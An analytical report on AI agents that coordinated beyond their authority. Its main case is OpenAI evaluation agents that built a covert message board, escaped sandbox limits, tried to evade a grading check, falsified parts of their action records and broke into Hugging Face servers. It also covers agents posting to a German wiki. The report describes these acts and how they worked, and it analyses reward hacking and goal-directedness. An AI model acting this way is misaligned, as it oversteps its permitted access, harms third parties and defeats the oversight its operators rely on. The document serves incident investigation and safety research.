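# Coordinated unauthorised actions by AI agents: agency, incentives and responsibility

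## What the question means and what would answer it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set each agent a separate computer security exercise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave notes for one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. None of this was part of their exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

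One explanation for coordinated unauthorised actions by AI agents is that the agents pursued goals and worked together to reach them. Another is that they responded to rewards, tasks and surroundings that people had set up. The choice between these explanations affects what engineers should fix and whom it is fair to hold responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, combines the two in its proposals for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

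### Agents, instances and rewards

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step based on that result. An instance is one such run. Many instances of one model can run at once, with identical parameters, but they can't see each other's work unless someone gives them a way to. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack were instances of an unreleased OpenAI model, the internal research model. The rest, as far as METR could tell, were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

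Developers run thousands of instances of a model together to measure its ability. Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack software, so that it can design suitable safeguards. It switches some safeguards off for these tests to measure the most the model can do. The July test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Testers repeat tasks and vary the reasoning budget, because a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt, or solve it only with a larger budget. Twenty attempts at each task would come to almost 18,000 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for several days. An automatic program, the scorer, decides whether an agent has passed. Some tasks had an unintended fault that made them impossible to solve by any permitted method.

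Reinforcement learning is training that makes a behaviour more likely when a reward signal follows it. For computing tasks, the signal often comes from a program that checks the result, such as by running tests on code the model has written. The check is a proxy for what the designers want, and a model can sometimes satisfy it without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which compares a true reward R with the imperfect proxy R̃ that the learning process optimises. The proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the expected return under R̃ while lowering the expected return under R, and unhackable otherwise. For example, an agent might switch from repairing part of a program to deleting the tests the program fails, which raises the pass rate but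 leaves the software worse than the partial repair would have.

That definition does not mention motive. A model can hack a reward whether or not it represents the reward, so a record of reward hacking is not enough to choose between the two explanations. The chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning before it acts or answers, gives more direct evidence about motives. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down, and that the written reasoning often does not correspond clearly to the final action.

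### Coordination and what resembles it

Instances coordinate when they adjust their actions in response to one another. Copies of one model can also behave alike without any contact, because they have the same parameters and have run into the same obstacle. In the July records, for example, METR found that the agent that started the main message board did not know other instances had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so the copies had the same idea independently. Coordination began when an instance read a note and did something it would not otherwise have done, such as taking over another instance's unfinished research.

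Coordination differs from similar but independent behaviour in that removing the messages between agents would change what they do. This is hard to establish after the event, and harder still when the agents are copies. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense alone, possibly because the sender and reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist in cooperative AI, describes two ways many instances could go wrong together. Behaviour may spread from agent to agent, or a feature of their shared environment may trigger the same behaviour in each. Anderson treats both as correlated failure, but only the spread from agent to agent involves coordination. The two need different remedies, because closing a channel stops messages but doesn't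 change the environment that every copy meets.

Agents may also fit their work together because people direct them. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave these to separate sub-agents. The work was divided as thoroughly as in the July attack, but the plan was the hackers'. Legitimate products also divide work. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to hand tasks to sub-agents through an official collaboration tool. In the July case, by contrast, the instances adjusted to one another even though the operator had meant to keep them isolated, and no person is known to have directed them.

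### Agency as goal-directedness

Agency here means goal-directedness, the capacity to choose methods, and change them, to bring about an outcome. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. Whether a group of agents can itself be an agent is a separate question.

The best-known account of goal-directedness comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, mainly in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does best to ask which move would help it win, because tracing the circuits would take far too long. In Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and goals in the only sense that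 matters, and there is no further fact to look for inside it. When METR writes that the agents "believed" something about the scorer, the word can be read in this modest sense.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation in *Agents and devices* (2018). They describe a system both as a device, which is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an agent that optimises some function. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. A system that takes a new path to the same place whenever someone blocks the old one soon becomes hard to describe as a device.

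Predictive success may still be too low a standard. Even a thermostat meets it, if only as a limiting case, and meeting it provides little evidence about whether a goal would persist in a different setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that behaviour becomes a weaker signal as systems improve, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well as long as good behaviour is useful to it. The paper therefore examines internal representations as well as behaviour.

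Another stricter account, by Chiappetta and Mahari and summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), requires purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. It draws on American case law and philosophical texts about intent. Their protocol tests for purpose by checking whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to redirect the system, and from one turn to the next. On the scale, a system at level 0 represents no goal and merely reacts, one at level 1 can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and one at level 4 sustains self-directed agency across contexts.

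An agent that spends two days looking for ways past a scorer, and tries another each time one fails, easily meets Dennett's criterion. Its place on Chiappetta and Mahari's scale is less clear, since its goal may vanish as soon as the exercise ends. Anderson makes the same distinction between context-dependent goals, which govern behaviour in one kind of situation, and context-independent goals, which a system pursues everywhere. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the sceptical position that goal-directedness depends on the observer.

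Early coverage of the attack confused these distinctions. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The passage's point was that the AI acted without malice, but completing a task is itself goal-directed. The absence of malice leaves open whether the agents had goals.

### Three levels of incentive

An incentive is anything that makes a behaviour advantageous. In a case like the July attack, incentives operate at three levels, and different people control them at different times.

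The reward in training comes earliest, and by the time a test begins it remains only as dispositions in the model. After OpenAI published a first timeline, Willison (2026) suspected that the key to what went wrong was that the trouble began while OpenAI was training a new model. The timing matters because the break-in happened during an evaluation, which does not normally update the model, so a passing score in July would not have reinforced anything. If the agents pursued one anyway, they already had that tendency before the evaluation.

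The next level is the design of the task and its scoring, which includes what counts as a pass, what obstacles the agents face and which tools they can use. If a task is impossible, agents can pass only by cheating. Agents can also respond to an incentive that they mistakenly believe exists. In this case, they believed the scorer was reading their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they spent much of their joint effort trying to evade that check. OpenAI ran no such check, according to METR, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. Only the scoring rules as the agents understood them, not as written, explain this behaviour.

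The organisation has its own incentives. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that models that can work persistently for long periods are crucial for complex tasks, and that it trains models to communicate so that they can work quickly and in a distributed manner. Anderson expects companies to have strong incentives to extend this training as they prepare agents for larger tasks. Nobody at this level rewards break-ins, and these incentives affect the agents only through the training and tests they lead people to build.

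### How rewards can produce goals

The two explanations may both be true. A reward is part of the training process, and that process can give the trained model goals, including ones its designers did not intend.

The standard case is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and it learns to run to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not favour the intended goal, and the difference shows only in a level where the coin is somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning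 and adds that the model must be capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of skill.

The distinction between incompetence and goal misgeneralisation matters in practice. Ngo and colleagues point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that better planning usually fixes incompetence but can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. The same ambiguity could arise in training on computing tasks, where "solve the exercise" and "get a pass from the scorer" earn the same reward if no shortcut exists.

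Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward does not generally become the goal of the system it trains. A reward, he says, strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a robot receives a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens routines for recognising rubbish and carrying it. The update does not strengthen thoughts about reward, because they did not lead to the act. If the robot later discovers that a button triggers the updates, it has no trained tendency to press the button.

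One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a great deal of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal state is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Likewise, evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at fitness. Turner counts an agent as a true reward optimiser only if it reliably takes the reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both.

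One commenter on the essay agrees that trained policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but objects that deep reinforcement learning typically does search for policies that achieve a lot of reward. A more specific reply addresses a case that Turner acknowledged he had not analysed, in which a language model is pretrained on a vast body of text before reinforcement learning begins. That text includes material about graders, benchmarks and rewards, so the model can already be thinking about the grader before it acts successfully. Training can then strengthen those thoughts through the same mechanism Turner describes.

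Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised an experiment that bears on this reply. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set the grader rewards a certain style of code while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style; in the other set the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. The measure, which they call the grader gap, is a subtraction:

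grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it) − (rate of the style when the grader opposes it and the other authority favours it)

A model indifferent to the grader has a gap around zero or below, and a large positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at checkpoints of an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. It tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while preferences between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. To check the method, they also measured an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding feature, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in a second model with the same kind of training.

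The result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend increasingly on what it thinks its grader wants. When that happens, explanations from incentives and from goals describe two stages of one process. The result does not refute Turner, who denied only that reward would become the primary thing an agent values. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else. Also, o3 was not the model behind the July attack.

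### Four hypotheses

"Agency or incentives" is therefore too coarse a question to put to the evidence. Four narrower hypotheses are easier to test.

The least demanding possibility is a habit. Training has strengthened a routine, and a cue in the context triggers it without the model weighing outcomes. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped and never reasons about the reward process. In July, the cue might have been a blocked task beside a shared service, or a note from another instance.

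An agent might instead pursue the task score. It represents the scorer, predicts what the scorer will accept, and acts accordingly. Such an agent values other instances as sources of information and labour. It can pursue the score strongly in a test and not at all elsewhere. Anderson uses strong reward-seeking as his example of a goal that is dangerous even though it depends on context.

The agents may also have learned to help their peers. METR attributes the rush to join the attack partly to the agents' general inclination to help other agents. One researcher suggested to METR's investigators that earlier training to collaborate could explain why agents took up each other's requests. If that is correct, helping had become almost an end in itself, and an agent might do it even when doing so hurt its own task.

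The last hypothesis is that the plan came from human direction or role-play rather than the agents' own aims. A person may be directing the agents, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, or the model may be continuing a familiar story, since its training text contains plenty of fiction and speculation about machines that band together. The OpenAI agents called themselves a "swarm", which is consistent with role-play but is weak evidence for it. Human direction has little support in the July case, because each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw in its target and a warning that other approaches would fail.

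The hypotheses can all be true at once. An agent may go to the message board out of habit, stay because it is interested in the score, and join someone else's project because it is disposed to help.

### Five tests

The most obvious test is to remove the payoff. If an agent carries on when no score is at stake, pursuit of the score cannot fully explain its behaviour. But the agent has to believe that the score is gone, and models may not believe what a prompt tells them. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper behind the experiment with the two copies, proposes changing beliefs by fine-tuning. It notes that the technique could also be used to study other dispositions.

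Blocking the route an agent is using shows whether it will switch to another. An agent acting from habit should stall or repeat the same action, while one with a goal should look for another way. Flexibility alone does not show which goal the agent has.

A better test of whether an agent is pursuing only its own score is whether it will risk that score to help other agents. METR found agents that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as pursuit of their own scores. But some of them already thought they were disqualified, so they had little to lose. To rule out that explanation, the test needs an agent that still expects to pass.

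It is easy to vary an agent's instructions but hard to interpret the effect. If an agent stops contacting other agents when told not to, it might have lost the cue for a habit, learned what the scorer penalises and avoided it to get a higher score, or stopped playing a role. Comparing several wordings helps, such as a bare prohibition and one that adds that nobody will check.

Investigating a model's training history requires access that only its developer can give. With that access, investigators can compare checkpoints, search old training runs, or retrain a model with parts of the data left out. METR could not query the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Outsiders studying the model that drove the attack must therefore rely on records and on experiments with other models.

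| Test | Habit triggered by context | Pursuit of the task score | Disposition to help peers | Human direction or role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour persist when it cannot pay? | Yes, wherever the cue appears | No, once the agent believes that no score is at stake | Yes, while other agents still ask for help | Yes, while the direction or the role continues |
| Do means change flexibly? | Little; the same moves recur | Yes, towards whatever the scorer seems to accept | Yes, towards whatever other agents need | Only as far as the director or the story allows |
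| Does an agent accept a cost to itself? | Only by accident | No, unless its own score is already lost or it expects a return | Yes, even when it could still pass | Yes, if the order or the role calls for it |
| How far do instructions alter it? | Unevenly; much if the wording removes the cue | Much if they change beliefs about scoring, little if they only forbid | Much if they rule out helping, less if they only forbid cheating | Greatly; new orders or a new setting change the behaviour |
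| Does it depend on training history? | Yes, on past rewards for this routine after this cue | Yes; it grows with training against graders | Yes, on training that rewarded collaboration | Little for direction; for role-play, on the text the model learned from |

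## The Hugging Face attack as investigators reconstructed it

Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI examined its own systems with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning. OpenAI's report covers April to July, while METR's concentrates on 7 to 13 July. The two reports agree on the main sequence of events but differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face.

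### The first notes, May and June

The message board had a forerunner in training. In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several new research models, including the one that later drove the attack. Many training tasks ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. Agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and many runs shared.

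On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It could not open the links, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept looking for a solution for a long time. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its recorded reasoning shows that it did not expect this to work.

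From 13 May other agents found notes of this kind and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the store, so they did not need to exploit any security flaw to do this. By 26 May agents had found a way to the internet through Artifactory, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. METR read the transcript of the agent that OpenAI believes did this first. That agent had also come across a bulletin board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

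On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent activity continued and made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

The outage led to a wider investigation. On 5 July responders found accounts and configuration changes showing that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and put a rebuilt version into service on 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the board or of the significance of the contact between agents, although the responders on 27 June had already connected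 the two.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the model it was testing had been trained while the earlier board and the internet access existed. Wiping the store removed the notes, but not any habits the model had learned from that period.

### The new board

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. The earliest transcripts METR examined from the July runs begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had reached the outside internet again within about three hours.

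Agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory by the late afternoon of 8 July. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main board separately at about 23:00. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the faulty step, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same store and reasoned that some might have solved the same or a related problem, so its first message asked for ideas.

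Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founding agent seems not to have understood that it had started the exchange. When replies appeared, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR sorted the messages with automatic rules and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions or requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 that coordinated work, for example by claiming a task or asking others to wait. The agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, mostly compressed archives. The board's users were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

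GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about 5 per cent of the roughly 700 attackers. It may have been somewhat more common on the board, since it accounts for about a tenth of the transcripts in METR's main collection (122 of 1,196).

### A check that was not running

The agents could produce passing answers almost from the start. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested that the flags followed a formula that anyone could reconstruct from public information. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the formula's result. From then on, agents on the board could calculate the flag for any task, including the impossible ones.

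Agents had also found the research paper that describes ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that to pass the published version of the benchmark, an agent must submit the correct flag and must have used the intended flaw to get it. The agents inferred that another model would read their transcripts to check where each flag had come from. But OpenAI's own version of the scorer checked only the flag.

The mistake was reasonable, because the belief came from the benchmark's documentation and matched the warning in the agents' instructions that other approaches would fail. It was also hard to correct, because the scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting normally ended the agent's run. An agent that passed with a calculated flag therefore had no ordinary way to tell the others, which probably helped the error persist.

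Agents expected the scorer to find where a flag first appeared in the transcript and disqualify any agent that had seen its own calculated flag. They called such agents "poisoned". Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, and others approached poisoned agents when an experiment might ruin a run.

From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into three projects to get round the imagined check by altering the target software, the records of the agents' actions or the grading process. The agents made progress on parts of this work, but METR found no general method that had worked by 13 July. According to OpenAI, none of the work improved the evaluation score.

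### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI removed part of its name from the published report. The founder decided that this agent could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The founder also told it that the board could already calculate flags but that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained them. The handover therefore passed on the false belief along with the research.

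The successor decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often divided them further and passed parts on. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, with a higher share on 9 July and a lower one by 11 July, when other coordinators had become prominent. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

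Some long-running agents acted as recruiters. The successor told them to find agents with little budget left and persuade those agents to try experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Many agreed, and some crashed or ended their runs as a result.

The effort to study the scorer depended on such recruits. On 9 July an agent proposed that agents about to submit their answers leave behind an automatic signal that would report to the board when the scorer ran. Several tried it, and some set off false alarms and apologised. Interest faded until the successor appointed new agents to lead the project and told them to find volunteers. Early on 11 July one recruit, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The recruit's run was over, so the information was of no use to it, but later agents used it to aim their experiments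 more precisely.

The organisers also hoped to learn whether an agent had passed or failed. A report that a calculated flag had passed might have shown that the belief was false. METR describes no such report, though it could not establish how one later attempt ended.

Other practices developed without central direction. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created one because the main list of messages had grown too long. Its correspondents began to use the mailbox and made their own. Later an agent inspected a different mailbox and copied the idea. Similar agents facing the same difficulty had therefore started the convention at least twice, and it then spread through contact between them.

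Agents also developed rules for shared resources. They named an "owner" for a file or project and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to delay or forbid an action. In one case, a team had placed a file in the shared store and agreed that only its owner could replace it. The file disappeared while the owner was not responding. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long another agent had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the second agent. Agents also waited during the attack, when a coordinator asked the whole "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data.

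### Where coordination failed

The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, which was too short for anyone to reply, and went ahead. Another found that someone had changed shared files despite its request to hold, which meant a planned job would run the wrong code. OpenAI quotes a complaint posted on the board that one agent's processes on Hugging Face's servers were blocking another's work and that the agent responsible had ignored requests to pause.

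Agents also could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically, so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

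Bad guesses also spread through the board. The agents' virtual machines sometimes restarted in waves, and the agents wanted to predict and cause these waves. One agent noticed a similar interval between two waves and warned others that a third was coming. They hurried their plans, but no wave came then. Earlier, one agent had urged another to try to cause a restart. The second agent never reported back, and eventually there was a warning on the board not to repeat the experiment.

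METR finds it hard to say how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. It thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The experiments on the scorer best support that view, since a lone agent could not have used information that arrived after its run had ended. But coordination also spread the false belief, which led hundreds of agents to spend their budgets on a problem that none of them had.

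### The attack on Hugging Face

The founder of the board began the search for a way into Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July it noticed a restricted dataset there that contained another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The same morning, agents took control of a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal's own platform remained secure. They later used the workspace as a base for the attack.

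On 10 July, at about 09:40 UTC, an agent named 38148c came across valid Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them with the others. OpenAI counts 14 of them. Agents spent the rest of that day requesting access to private datasets, with limited success.

The next day the agents broke in by combining exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, 38148c obtained internal data from one of the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and agents began to leave other projects. The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack rose quickly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, though some may have taken part only briefly. At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and became one of the main coordinators, assigning others to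 parts of the operation. By then most of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers in total, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Instances of the internal research model did most of this. An instance of GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the break-in on a different server, and others copied or read small amounts of private data.

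At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued for another day without the coordinators who had organised its first phase. Agents collected more credentials on the afternoon of 12 July and copied source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out that day.

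### Discovery

The agents then turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 13 July they regained administrator control of Artifactory. On 19 July agents based on a different internal model, working in a separate evaluation, found notes and files that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain that control again. The same day, agents obtained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

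Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had not yet connected the incident with its tests.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. It concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that afternoon. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had been investigating the same incident and had already replaced two of these credentials. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

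Responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the models and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Early press coverage took a similar view. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, said the models had broken out of their test environment to steal the answers to a benchmark. METR concludes instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

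The order of events supports METR's account. The agents could calculate the correct flags by 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face, so they had no need to steal them. They thought they lacked a way to satisfy the second check. OpenAI accepts much of this in its summary, writing that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag because of what they believed about the grader.

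The disagreement is partly about the word "solution", which can mean the flag or a worked example of how to exploit the intended flaw. An agent that expected the scorer to examine its method could have used a worked example even if it already had the flag. Records of other agents' attempts might have provided one and shown how the scorer judged those attempts. METR acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to separate. Its AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

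### How METR investigated, and the limits of its evidence

Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought.

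The evidence improved between visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested this collection by randomly sampling messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face, it could trace only three. OpenAI then ran a simple search for traces of the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier collection. When METR repeated the test with 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. It estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

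The events are therefore well covered, but their interpretation is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and the investigators could not read them all. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It produced more than a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. They know of several errors, including a chart for which the model overlooked a large amount of data and a comparison in which it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

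METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR therefore worries that its report may describe the agents' motives too charitably or make their coordination look too impressive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

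Some agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Most actions also lacked exact times, so METR had to estimate them. Its estimates were usually accurate to within a few minutes, but some may be wrong by hours.

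OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It withheld details such as the size of the agents' budgets and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it was aware of a conflict while editing, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

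The two reports are also not fully independent. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and METR relied on OpenAI for its data and for some technical details of the intrusion. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to verify it.

The agreed scope of the investigation covered only events from 26 June to 13 July. It left out the earlier message boards in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the only detailed account of that comes from OpenAI.

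## Other reported cases and how strong the evidence of coordination is

For the Hugging Face attack, METR could compare the agents' messages with their written reasoning. There is less evidence about other cases, and some apparent groups of agents turned out to be a single agent or to have people behind them. To sort the cases, it helps to ask whether the instances communicated, who had instructed them, which of their actions went beyond their authority, and who has checked the account.

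### The German wiki

The best-documented other case also involves agents from OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported it on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in a decade. Published counts vary with what they cover. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) gives more than 15,000 edits according to Reuters and roughly 17,000 according to the researchers, whose total of 18,000 includes other sites.

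The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits, usually to answer five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could search and experiment without knowing what came next. After that it had very little time per question, once only 65 seconds. An agent that could read another's answers would have a large advantage. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it, and the agents found a way around that limit.

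From 24 May the agents posted lists of useful links. The lists alone are weak evidence of coordination, because an agent can post a list that no other agent reads. On 16 June the agents began to address one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. Four days later an agent posted a way round one of the network restrictions, and 14 minutes after that another agent reported that it had worked. If that report was true, the first agent's message changed what the second agent did, which is the defining feature of coordination.

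The agents also adapted to opposition. The wiki's administrator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent noticed this and made a backup page with a name that put it at the end of the queue. An agent merely repeating a habit would not have done this. But we can't tell from the page whether the agent was protecting its own score or looking after its peers.

It is still unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki, and nobody has produced evidence that a person suggested it to them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that new agents already knew where to look. He had no confirmation of this from OpenAI. If he is right, training led the agents to the site, and their messages explain only what they did once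 there.

Anyone can check the messages, because the researchers published their data and Willison turned it into a searchable database. OpenAI has not released the agents' chains of thought, so outsiders do not know why the agents wrote these messages to one another. collusion.wiki could not establish whether the task was part of training or testing. The number of agents involved is also unclear. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

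There is good evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Visitors from internet addresses linked to the company first came to the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day, though they resumed briefly in early July. OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, however, it disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication.

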